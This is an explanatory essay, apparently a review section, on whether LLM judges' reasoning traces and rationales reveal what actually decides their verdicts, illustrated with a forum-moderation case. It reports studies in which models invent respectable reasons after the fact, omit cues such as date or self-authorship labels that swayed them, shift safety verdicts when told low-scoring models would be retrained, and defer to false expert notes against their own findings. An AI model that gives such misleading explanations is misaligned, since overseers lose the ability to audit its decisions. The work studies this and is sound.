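Most of these tests can give the same result for an idle trace as for a trace that decides the case reliably:

| Test | If the trace is idle | If the trace decides and the judge reasons reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | same verdict | same verdict, if the post is easy to judge at a glance |
| Cut it short | same verdict | same verdict, once the deciding reason is on the page |
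| Write it again | same verdict | same verdict, because the new trace gives the same reasons |
| Read the early internal state | verdict predictable | verdict often predictable |
| Replace it with an argument for the opposite verdict | same verdict | opposite verdict |

If removing or shortening the trace changes the verdict, as in Feng and colleagues' results, that is evidence that the trace affects the verdict, but an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether it does. A test that is informative whether or not the verdict changes has to give the judge a trace it would not normally write.

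Devasier did this with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in all parts of its output gradually instead of writing from left to right. An experimenter can therefore fix the verdict and let the model supply the justification, or the reverse. Devasier first forced wrong verdicts on the model, which rationalised the wrong verdict in 56% of cases and justified the right one in the other 44%. Devasier then deleted the forced verdicts, masked words such as "true" and "supported" that would reveal them, and had the model choose a verdict with these justifications in place.

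Accuracy fell to 57.3%, from 86.2% under normal conditions. If all the justifications went into this test, a model that followed them without question would have scored about 44%, and one that ignored them about 86%. LLaDA was closer to following them. With justifications written by human annotators, it was right 97.1% of the time. (Some of the drop may have another cause. The model got only 17% of supported claims right but 73% of refuted ones, so muddled text may simply have pushed it towards "refuted".)

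The same model shows why early predictability is poor evidence that a verdict is fixed. LLaDA normally settled on a verdict within its first few steps, long before the justification was complete. When Devasier made it withhold the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy dropped to 71.9%. The model had often started with the right verdict and then abandoned it as errors built up in the text. This is one model of an unusual kind, tested in single runs, but one counterexample is enough to show that a verdict that can be read early may still change.

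Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted sentences in the traces of three open reasoning models that write from left to right. Each question asked for five famous examples of a category. When asked for the greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. Hao and colleagues then began the trace with a resolution to leave him out. Some versions gave a superficially reasonable motive, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others gave hatred of humans as the motive. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the motive.

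These traces plainly affected the lists. But "I must avoid Einstein" is more an instruction than an argument, and a list of great scientists has no correct answer to limit the trace's effect. A trace might have less influence on a judge with written rules. Even in this setting, DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 44% of lists when the motive was reasonable.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the planted reasoning gave a hateful motive, the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases. When the motive was reasonable, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it in 71% of cases, and the other two models in 35% and 14%. Otherwise, they mostly invented a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. So a trace can determine an answer even when the model's later rationale is false, and a forum that logs only the rationale would keep the less reliable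 of the two.

Neither Na nor Feng and colleagues gave a judge an opposed trace, but the forum could easily do so. It would have to choose the post with some care, because a judge that still answers "violation" after a trace that dismisses 555-0142 as fictional may have ignored the trace, or may have read it and rejected its argument as bad.

Edge cases avoid this problem because there are reasonable arguments on both sides. The forum could delete the phone number from the inhaler post and run the judge twice, supplying as its trace first an argument that "trading" excludes gifts and then an argument that it includes them. If the judge answers "no violation" after the first and "violation" after the second, its verdict on this post depends on its trace. If many such posts each get the same verdict both times, the traces probably don't affect the judge's verdicts on edge cases, where the forum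 most needs them.

Even when a verdict depends on the trace, a factor that is never mentioned in it may have determined what the judge wrote in the trace. Detecting such a factor requires experiments with planted cues.

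## Influences on the verdict that the judge does not mention

To find out whether something unmentioned influences a judge, an experimenter can add it to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers call such an addition a cue. It is a piece of information that should not matter to the verdict, such as a label stating who wrote an answer. If the cue changes the verdict and the judge's explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that mattered. (Whether that makes it unfaithful or only incomplete is a separate question.)

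According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered answer options to favour one of them, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option without mentioning the reordering. When Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in the prompts of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Swapping the labels

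Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to judges that compare two texts in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. For example, a judge reads two answers to the question of why the sky is blue, followed by one sentence stating that Response 1 "was written recently (in 2025)" and another stating that Response 2 "was written a long time ago (in 1950)". It picks the better answer and gives a short reason. The experimenter then swaps the two date labels, changes nothing else, and asks again.

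Suppose the judge first picks Response 1 and gives clarity as the reason. After the date labels on the two responses are swapped, it picks Response 2 and gives thoroughness as the reason. It picked the response labelled 2025 both times, but neither reason mentions the date. Either reason would satisfy a reader who saw only one run.

Exchanging the labels is a better test than adding a label to one answer and comparing the result with an unlabelled run. Both runs contain both labels, so the mere presence of a label cannot explain a change. Each answer also keeps its place, so the order of the answers cannot explain it either. (*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds blind and placebo conditions to a similar design.)

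Over many pairs, the verdict shift rate measures how much the verdicts follow the labels, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label. If the first is high and the second is low, the labels are changing verdicts, but most explanations don't mention them.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of stories and other creative pieces from the LitBench benchmark. The labels gave the text's source or date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B.

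The average shift, ignoring direction, was about 18% on factual answers and 23% on creative writing. Mentions went the other way, from 10% of explanations to 2%. Individual results varied a great deal:

| Judge | Labels exchanged | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 / 1950 | creative | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | educated / uneducated author | creative | 74% | 13% |
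| Gemma 3 27B | human / language model | creative | 45% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 / 1950 | factual | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 / 1950 | factual | 32% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black / white author | factual | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black / white author | factual | −3% | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71% could mean, for example, that it picked the first story in 85 pairs when that story was labelled 2025 and in only 14 when it was labelled 1950. None of its explanations mentioned the date.

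The 10% average describes none of these judges well. Gemma and Qwen account for more than nine-tenths of the mentions on factual answers. On those answers, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3 Haiku mentioned the author's education in about 3% of their explanations and never mentioned the other labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found no mentions, but its judges were GPT-4o and Gemini.

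Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on implicit shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended, as they are for stories. Mentions may also drop because dates and education can be relevant to whether a factual answer is right. An explanation of genetics from 1950 would be out of date, so a judge has good reason to mention the date, but a story is no worse for being old. This second explanation fits the results for dates and education, but not Qwen's frequent mentions of ethnicity.

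Some of these cues are not entirely irrelevant. GPT-4o shifted by 18% when labels attributed one factual answer to a human expert in the field and the other to an unknown source. A person who could not check the answers might well do the same. But even a sensible reason belongs in the explanation, and this one never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations.

### What the two figures can hide

Qwen mentioned the authors' ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations of factual verdicts, yet its verdicts barely shifted. Mentions alone are therefore not enough to tell what influences a judge. The acknowledgment rate, as defined, would presumably count an explanation that called ethnicity irrelevant as a mention too.

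The small shift doesn't prove that ethnicity had no influence, though. The text of the paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places. The tables report something else, namely the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two arrangements. In 100 pairs, let *a* be the number in which the judge picks the answer labelled "Black author" both times, and *b* the number in which it picks the answer labelled "white author" both times. In the remaining pairs, it sticks to the same answer whatever the labels. Then:

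flipped verdicts = *a* + *b*

reported shift = *a* − *b*

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the reported figure. Qwen's −3% could come from 3 flipped verdicts or from 99. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively neutral about ethnicity, but a judge that favoured Black authors on some questions and white authors on others could produce the same figure. A large shift does require many flips. For Claude 3 Haiku, *a* − *b* is 71, so at least 71 verdicts flipped.

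The acknowledgment rate also covers all explanations, including those for pairs in which the label changed nothing and there may be no influence to acknowledge. GPT-4o's zero for dates on factual answers is still informative, since at least 30 pairs flipped and it mentioned the date in none of them. Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret because, although it is high enough to cover every flip in Qwen's 32% shift, the mentions may have come mostly in pairs that didn't flip.

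The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason, so these explanations are rationales. The experiment therefore shows that judges' justifications omit influences, but not whether a trace written before the verdict would have mentioned them. Such a trace might have, since Hao and colleagues found that models invented respectable reasons afterwards for choices they had explained differently in their traces. The judges in the experiment were also already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026.

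### Judges that reason before the verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the forum's. Its judges labelled single AI responses "safe" or "unsafe". The cue was a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In one version, models with low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently removed from use. In a third, models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

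One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote a reasoning trace before giving its verdict. It flagged 23.3% of one set of borderline responses as unsafe when the prompt mentioned millions of users, and 33.1% without that cue. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge did not acknowledge the consequences in any of the 4,560 traces it wrote under the three cues.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The drop of almost 10 points was the largest that Gupta and colleagues highlight, and the same sentence made the judge slightly stricter on borderline responses from a second benchmark. The finding of zero mentions is also hard to believe. Gupta and colleagues searched the traces for words and phrases that included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and thousands of traces about harmful content should contain some of these by chance. Their detailed results also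 cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. A faulty search or missing traces could explain the zero at least as well as the judge never mentioning the cue.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models reason about job, loan and university applications and then accept or reject them. For each factor tested, they made two versions of the same application that differed only in that factor. They counted how often the decision flipped in each direction and checked whether the imbalance was larger than chance would produce. Opposite flips can still hide an influence in this test, but the calculation uses both counts.

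Arcuschin and colleagues also counted mentions more carefully, looking only at cases where the decision had flipped. A language model checked whether each trace cited the factor as a reason, and merely repeating it from the application did not count. They called the influence unverbalized if the traces cited the factor in no more than 30% of these cases.

Most of the models were influenced by factors they did not mention, though the effects were much smaller than Claude 3 Haiku's. In one test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one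 applicant, but as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other.

Religion may have affected this decision through the reasoning in the trace. Replacing Claude's reasoning about debt might well change its decision, but wouldn't explain why Claude assessed the same debt so differently in the two applications.

Training a model to reason did not reduce the number of unverbalized influences in the one comparison that Arcuschin and colleagues made. On loan applications, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family.

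Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it often dismissed such factors, such as by calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The language model that checked for reasons sometimes counted these dismissals as reasons, so the test may have missed factors that influenced Grok even though its traces dismissed them. As with Qwen's remarks about ethnicity, a dismissal doesn't show whether the factor affected the decision.

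### Current judges

Some of the best-known cues no longer have much effect. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five judges of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, write a short explanation and then a verdict. To allow for chance, they sent each original prompt twice. They then took the share of verdicts that changed when they added the cue and subtracted the share that changed on repetition. Changes in either direction count, so opposite changes do not cancel out.

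Reversing the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance. For two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the figures were 37% and 21%. Claims that most people preferred one answer, or that a famous model had written it, also had little effect on the newer judges. But they still reacted to an emotional tone and to invented citations attached to the better answer. (The rewriting that added the emotion may also have made an answer less clear, in which case marking it down would be reasonable.)

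At least one form of authorship label still affects recent judges' scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, score sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and half of these descriptions were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average under the "own" label, while who had actually selected the ingredients had no detectable effect. GPT-5.5 marked down the sets labelled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked up those labelled as its own.

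Lukassen and colleagues and Chae and colleagues both found that cues still influence current judges, but neither group counted how often the judges mentioned those cues. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, did examine the judges' explanations, for a cue that there is little reason to leave out. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and citations, and allowed the judges to declare a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 86% of the time, and the other two did so about half the time.

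When the answer with citations won, every rationale that Zhao and colleagues checked mentioned sources or citations. So did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's rationales for ties on the same questions, where the citations had not decided the outcome. Only 15.6% of DeepSeek's rationales for ties mentioned them, so a mention in DeepSeek's rationales is much better evidence of influence than one in GPT-5.5's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the difference between perceiving a cue and using it.

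The rationales also tended to present the cue as a merit, describing the answer with citations as better supported or easier to verify, although the other answer had the same content. A moderator who read this would learn that the citations mattered, but might not realise that they added nothing.

A reader can sometimes tell from a trace that something has gone wrong, whether or not the judge mentions the cue. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code and query databases to check whether another AI system has completed a task. They added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work and found it incomplete when it was complete, or the reverse. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

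In between 67% and 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the verdict in the note. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied and then failed the work anyway. Anyone reading that trace would notice that the verdict did not follow from the evidence. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking once they found something that fitted the note. Brown and colleagues could identify this behavior partly because they also had each judge's trace from a run without the note, whereas a moderator usually has only one trace.

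Cues therefore still affect current judges' verdicts, though fewer of the familiar ones do. It is less certain whether current judges also fail to mention these cues in their traces. For judges that reason before giving a verdict, the counts of how often they mention cues come from models of 2025 or earlier, and outsiders cannot read the raw traces of the leading hosted models.

The forum could still test its own judge. It might add "member since 2012" to a post in one run and "joined today" in another, repeat each run several times, count how often the verdict changes in each direction, and read the explanations only for the verdicts that changed. The inhaler post would suit this test if its phone number were deleted, because whether it counts as "trading" would then be a close decision that the member's history could tip. Lukassen and colleagues found signs that cues tip close decisions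 more often in models that return only probabilities. Across most of their tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that such a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

The judge might then read the offer as a gift from a long-standing member but as dealing from a new one. Each trace would contain a reasonable argument about the word "trading", and neither would mention how long the member had been on the forum.

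## Traces that are true but leave out a deciding reason

If the judge's verdict on the inhalers really depends on its argument about "trading", its trace is faithful even though it never mentions how long the member has been on the forum. But the member's time on the forum determined whether the judge made that argument.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a trace unfaithful. The November 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* makes completeness one of the conditions for faithfulness. It also requires that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps and, less strictly, that the reasoning be sound. To be complete, a trace has to report only the critical causes, not everything that happens inside the model. The paper treats some omissions as worse than others. A trace is "lossy, not false" if the model used a memorised shortcut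 but wrote out a longer method, and "actively misleading" if the model took its answer from a hint and then reasoned towards it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace's failure to mention a hint does not prove the trace unfaithful. A language model performs many computations in parallel, they say, so any description of them in sentences must omit most of them. A trace that does not mention a hint may be a compressed account of reasoning that the hint influenced.

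### Traces that leave out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. They gave three small models multiple-choice reasoning questions, and each prompt contained a hint towards an option that the model had not originally chosen. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that gave the answer, or black squares that marked it. When the model switched to the hinted option, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint, for every model, task and type of hint.

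Next, they replaced each of these silent traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. They also made the models unlearn single steps of their reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that allowed this test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

These results show that many traces that omitted the hint still influenced the answer, but not that they included the factor that decided it. A good score on a faithfulness metric does not show this either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) applied a different standard metric to traces that did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, and the metric tended to rate them as more faithful than genuine traces.

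Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 traces for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* traces leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and it hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since extra attempts should not help a model whose traces are unfaithful.

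This inference is weak. If a model mentions a hint at random in 13% of its traces, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The rise would therefore occur whatever the silent traces were like. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random mentions should produce similar growth for every type of hint, apart from differences in the base rate. But those differences could be enough to explain the contrast. If the model mentions a hint in 0.2% of its traces, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is only about 3%. In any case, a member whose post the forum removes gets only one explanation, which may leave out a reason that other traces would mention.

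Their better evidence comes from separating the routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the plain prompt and *x*ₕ the prompt with the hint. Let *c* be the trace that the model writes for the plain prompt, and *c*ₕ the trace it writes for the hinted one, which does not mention the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

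indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the trace generated without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint but keeps the trace generated with it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every task. The silent traces therefore carried part of the hint's influence into prompts that did not contain it, but not all of it, since the direct effect was often about as large. When the metadata gave the answer outright, most of the influence generally bypassed the trace.

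(Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, and it was poor at this: only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated the tests that altered the traces using only traces with no hint words in them, and their conclusions did not change.)

The forum could run the same test on the line "joined today" by deleting it, giving the judge the trace it wrote when the line was there, and asking for a verdict. If the judge still answers "violation", the argument about trading is enough to produce the verdict without the member's history. But the test wouldn't show the moderator that the judge might have argued the opposite for another member.

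A formal definition of completeness can miss this kind of omission. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call a trace complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, written I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt, A the answer and C the trace. Their standard example of an incomplete trace is one that leaves out a hint. But if the hint affects the answer only through the trace, the prompt adds no further information, and the trace counts as complete even though it never mentions the hint. An auditor looking for bias against new members would want such a trace to count as incomplete.

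*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* replies to Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence, accepting that they have urged caution about hint tests but insisting that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that models leave out things that changed their answers. A person relying on the trace has the same problem whether or not the omission is called unfaithful.

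### Valid reasoning without the key fact

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, tested whether a reader can notice an omission because the remaining reasoning doesn't hold together. They gave six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters questions on school science, arithmetic and yes-or-no facts. They put the right answer into the prompt, disguised as a user's guess, and called it the key fact. For each model, they took 30 cases in which adding the key fact changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one of the three researchers read all 180 traces.

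For each of the six models, between 90% and 100% of traces did not acknowledge the guess. Of the traces that left it out, between 37% and 59% per model were still logically valid derivations of the answer. Across all six models, 87 of the 173 traces that omitted the guess were valid, so checking the logic would not have flagged about half of them.

The experiment by Richards and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that these valid derivations did not produce the answers. A guess of 42 might lead a model to abandon a bad approach and find a good one, and the new derivation might then produce 42. They could have tested this by keeping the new trace and removing the guess, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their hints. The experiment also had no comparison with an irrelevant sentence, so it doesn't rule out that some answers changed merely because the prompt did. On arithmetic, for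 example, the guess raised Llama 3.1's accuracy only from 35.2% to 37.8%.

The experiment shows that a reader can find every step of a trace correct and still miss something that changed the answer. Richards and colleagues avoid estimating how often this happens on ordinary questions, where nobody has planted a key fact or knows what to look for.

The missing factor can also be a legitimate reason for the decision. In a medical question from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's decisions, 0.32 compared with 0.10 for the next most influential factor. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, though they always mentioned the patient's vital signs. A doctor reading the explanations might well conclude that Claude had ignored the patient's mental status.

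These experiments reveal particular omissions, but none gives the full list of reasons that would have been enough to produce the answer. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a trace is complete.

### Sufficient reasons and recourse

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) uses a program that applies written rules to refuse a request. A language model, usually given the rules, then explains the refusal. Because the program is exact, Arunkumar can compute the full list of reasons for every refusal. But the language model is explaining another system's decisions, so the results do not show whether a judge's own trace is faithful.

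The program treats a request as a list of facts. A set of facts is sufficient for refusal if the program refuses every request that contains them. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer guarantee a refusal if any one fact were removed. Suppose the forum used such a program and it counted gifts as trading. For the inhaler post, the offer of medicine would be one sufficient reason and the phone number would be another. The two facts together would also guarantee a refusal, but they would not be a sufficient reason, because either is enough alone.

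Some facts define what the person is asking for, such as the kind of grant a student wants. Learning that a different kind is available doesn't help that student. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would get the request accepted without changing what the person asked for.

The central result is that an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it touches every reason, meaning that it cites at least one changeable fact from each. The request itself must not already guarantee a refusal, since no explanation could help then. Set aside the facts that define the request, and let "reasons" mean the smallest sets of other facts that guarantee a refusal of it. The proof has two parts:

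1. Suppose the explanation misses one reason entirely. The person changes only facts that the explanation cites, so every fact in the missed reason stays the same. Those facts guarantee a refusal of this request. Whatever the person changes, the program refuses again.
2. Suppose the explanation touches every reason. Hold fixed all the facts that the person would not be changing. If these guaranteed a refusal, they would contain a whole reason. But the explanation cites a changeable fact from every reason, so no reason lies wholly among the fixed facts. They do not guarantee a refusal, and some change to the cited facts must succeed.

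A hitting set is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection. Arunkumar claims no new theory here. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) builds on work by Reiter and gives the general version, in which each smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is a hitting set for all the smallest sets whose change can reverse it, and vice versa.

An explanation that cites one reason therefore gives recourse only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others. If the reasons have no facts in common, citing just one never gives recourse, even if it is true.

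### Two bars to public housing

US public housing rules provide a real example. Under eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, an agency may not rent a public housing unit to a family whose net assets exceed $100,000, adjusted for inflation, or who owns a suitable home it has the right to live in and sell. HUD's *2026 HUD Inflation-Adjusted Values* puts the current limit at $105,574.

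In Arunkumar's case, a family has too much in assets and also owns a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct paragraph of the regulations. Everything in the explanation was true. However, the reasons for refusal were:

R₁ = {assets over the limit}

R₂ = {owns a suitable home}

The explanation cites only the fact in R₁, so it misses R₂. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home. An explanation that cited both facts would be recourse-valid. For instance, the family could reduce its assets and offer the home for sale, since the regulation exempts families whose home is for sale. This may soon affect many applicants, because HUD announced in *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026) that it will enforce the asset rules for most housing agencies from January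 2027.

In the forum case, the answer depends on what the member is asking for. Suppose the member mainly wants to find new owners for the uncle's belongings and could leave the inhalers out. Under the wide reading of "trading", the medicine and the phone number are then separate reasons, so an explanation needs to cite both rules, not just Rule B.

If the member specifically wants to give away the inhalers, the offer of medicine is part of the request and is enough by itself to guarantee a refusal. No explanation can give the member recourse, so it is useful to say that no rewording will help. Arunkumar did not measure whether models tell people this, but it would often be the right answer under the study's benefit rules. When Arunkumar also held fixed the facts that an applicant cannot change, such as citizenship, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons had no remedy.

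### Reasons that share a fact

Citing one reason can be enough even when there are several. Suppose a forum bans new accounts from posting links and from posting photographs, and a new member posts both. One reason is that a new account posted a link, and the other is that a new account posted a photograph. An explanation that states the first reason in full includes the fact that the account is new, which is also part of the second reason, so the member can wait until the account is old enough and then post everything.

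But the member might read the same explanation, delete the link, and be refused again because of the photograph. Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, not that the explanation identify which one.

Arunkumar's study includes one system of this kind, a policy for deciding who may do what in a code repository. All its reasons for refusal involve the person's role, so any one of them gives recourse. A change that addresses every reason may not be available if the person's request has to stay the same. In a policy for software containers, updates to an existing container can't cause violations, so a person could in theory avoid them all by asking for an update. That doesn't help someone who needs a new container.

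### How often explanations leave people refused

Arunkumar took seven rule systems from access control and from US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons were ones where no single reason would give recourse. This follows from the rules alone, before any model writes an explanation. (Arunkumar gave every possible combination of facts equal weight, so these are not rates among real applicants.)

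Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations under several prompts. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the rules determined whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. On a sample of 200 explanations, this procedure's answer matched a human reader's 95% of the time.

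Arunkumar used AUROC to test whether citing a true reason predicts recourse. AUROC measures how well a signal separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the eleven smaller open models, it was 0.93 when the refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several. In the system whose reasons share a fact, it was 0.78. Checking that an explanation cites a true reason is therefore a good way to test its usefulness when a refusal has one reason, but is no better than chance in most cases with several.

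Stating a reason in full did not help either. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full for a refusal with several reasons, 37% left the person refused no matter how they changed the cited facts. Explanations gave recourse 49% of the time when they stated exactly one reason in full and 48% of the time when they stated none in full. An explanation that states no reason in full can still give recourse because it can cite part of several reasons.

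Recourse became rarer as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with more reasoning | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

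Reasoning made a large difference. Three of the four open models in the fourth column could switch their thinking on or off, while the other's reasoning could only be raised or lowered. On the refusals chosen for having several reasons, extra reasoning raised these models' success rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a refusal had four or more reasons, six of the nine models in the last two columns gave recourse less than 80% of the time. The commercial models mostly ran at low effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on these refusals and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points. There were only 34 such refusals, so the exact figures are uncertain.

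The default prompt may cause some of the decline. With four or more reasons, the smallest change that works involves 4.5 facts on average, which is a lot to fit in a short audit log note. In a separate test, three small models wrote explanations addressed to the person, and removing the four-sentence limit raised their success rates by 10 to 25 points.

### Asking whether the advice would work

Arunkumar then had three judge models grade 2,800 of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges saw the rules, the case and the person's request. The questions included whether the stated reasons were true and whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons.

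When asked about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.62. When asked about the outcome, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so the outcome question works well only with a capable judge.

The judge's overall quality rating also worked well when it came right after its answer about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Answering the outcome question first had apparently led it to consider something it might otherwise have neglected.

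A moderator could ask the same question about the forum judge's trace. If the member deletes the phone number and changes nothing else, will the forum accept the post? To answer, the moderator would have to decide what "trading" means, but the judge can write a trace that cites only Rule B without deciding this. Arunkumar's judges had an easier task because the facts and rules were already precise.

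Even a recourse-valid explanation may give bad advice. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell people exactly what to change in their requests, then made those changes. Between 25% and 34% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but the changes succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases. When an explanation was recourse-valid, the changes it proposed worked about 60% of the time.

### Asking for every rule

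Explanations became more recourse-valid when Arunkumar added a sentence telling the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal, "not only one". The prompt that asked what to change had not improved them. With the added sentence, the success rate rose by 14 to 61 points for all fourteen open models that had started below 90%. Gemma-3-12B went from 23% to 84%. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

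As the table shows, the instruction helped less when there were many reasons, but it worked well combined with reasoning. With both, two open models gave recourse in 84% to 90% of refusals with four or more reasons.

Longer explanations pass the test more easily, since one that cites every changeable fact will include part of every reason. Arunkumar therefore measured what share of the cited facts belonged to a real reason. This share fell for ten of the eleven small models when they had to name every rule, and the average number of cited facts rose from 3.3 to 4.6. The extra facts increased recourse for each of these models by more than the same number of randomly chosen facts would have, so they were not just padding. A forum that has an exact decision program can avoid the trade-off by giving the explaining model the computed reasons. When the prompt included those reasons, three small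 models gave recourse 95% of the time on average.

Official guidance sometimes favours shorter lists of reasons. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, but advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. This advice is reasonable for a credit score, where improving one factor can make up for weakness in another. It is less suitable for rules like those on public housing, where each bar still applies even if the applicant resolves the others.

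The effect of asking for every rule may be much smaller when the model also makes the decision. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six open models apply policies, contracts and regulations to cases. Among traces that led to correct decisions, an average of 40.2% were incomplete. The larger of two gpt-oss models did better, at 28.9%. Telling the models to state every condition, applicable rule, piece of evidence and step in combining them lowered the average by only 2 percentage points in ordinary prose and 1.3 in a structured format.

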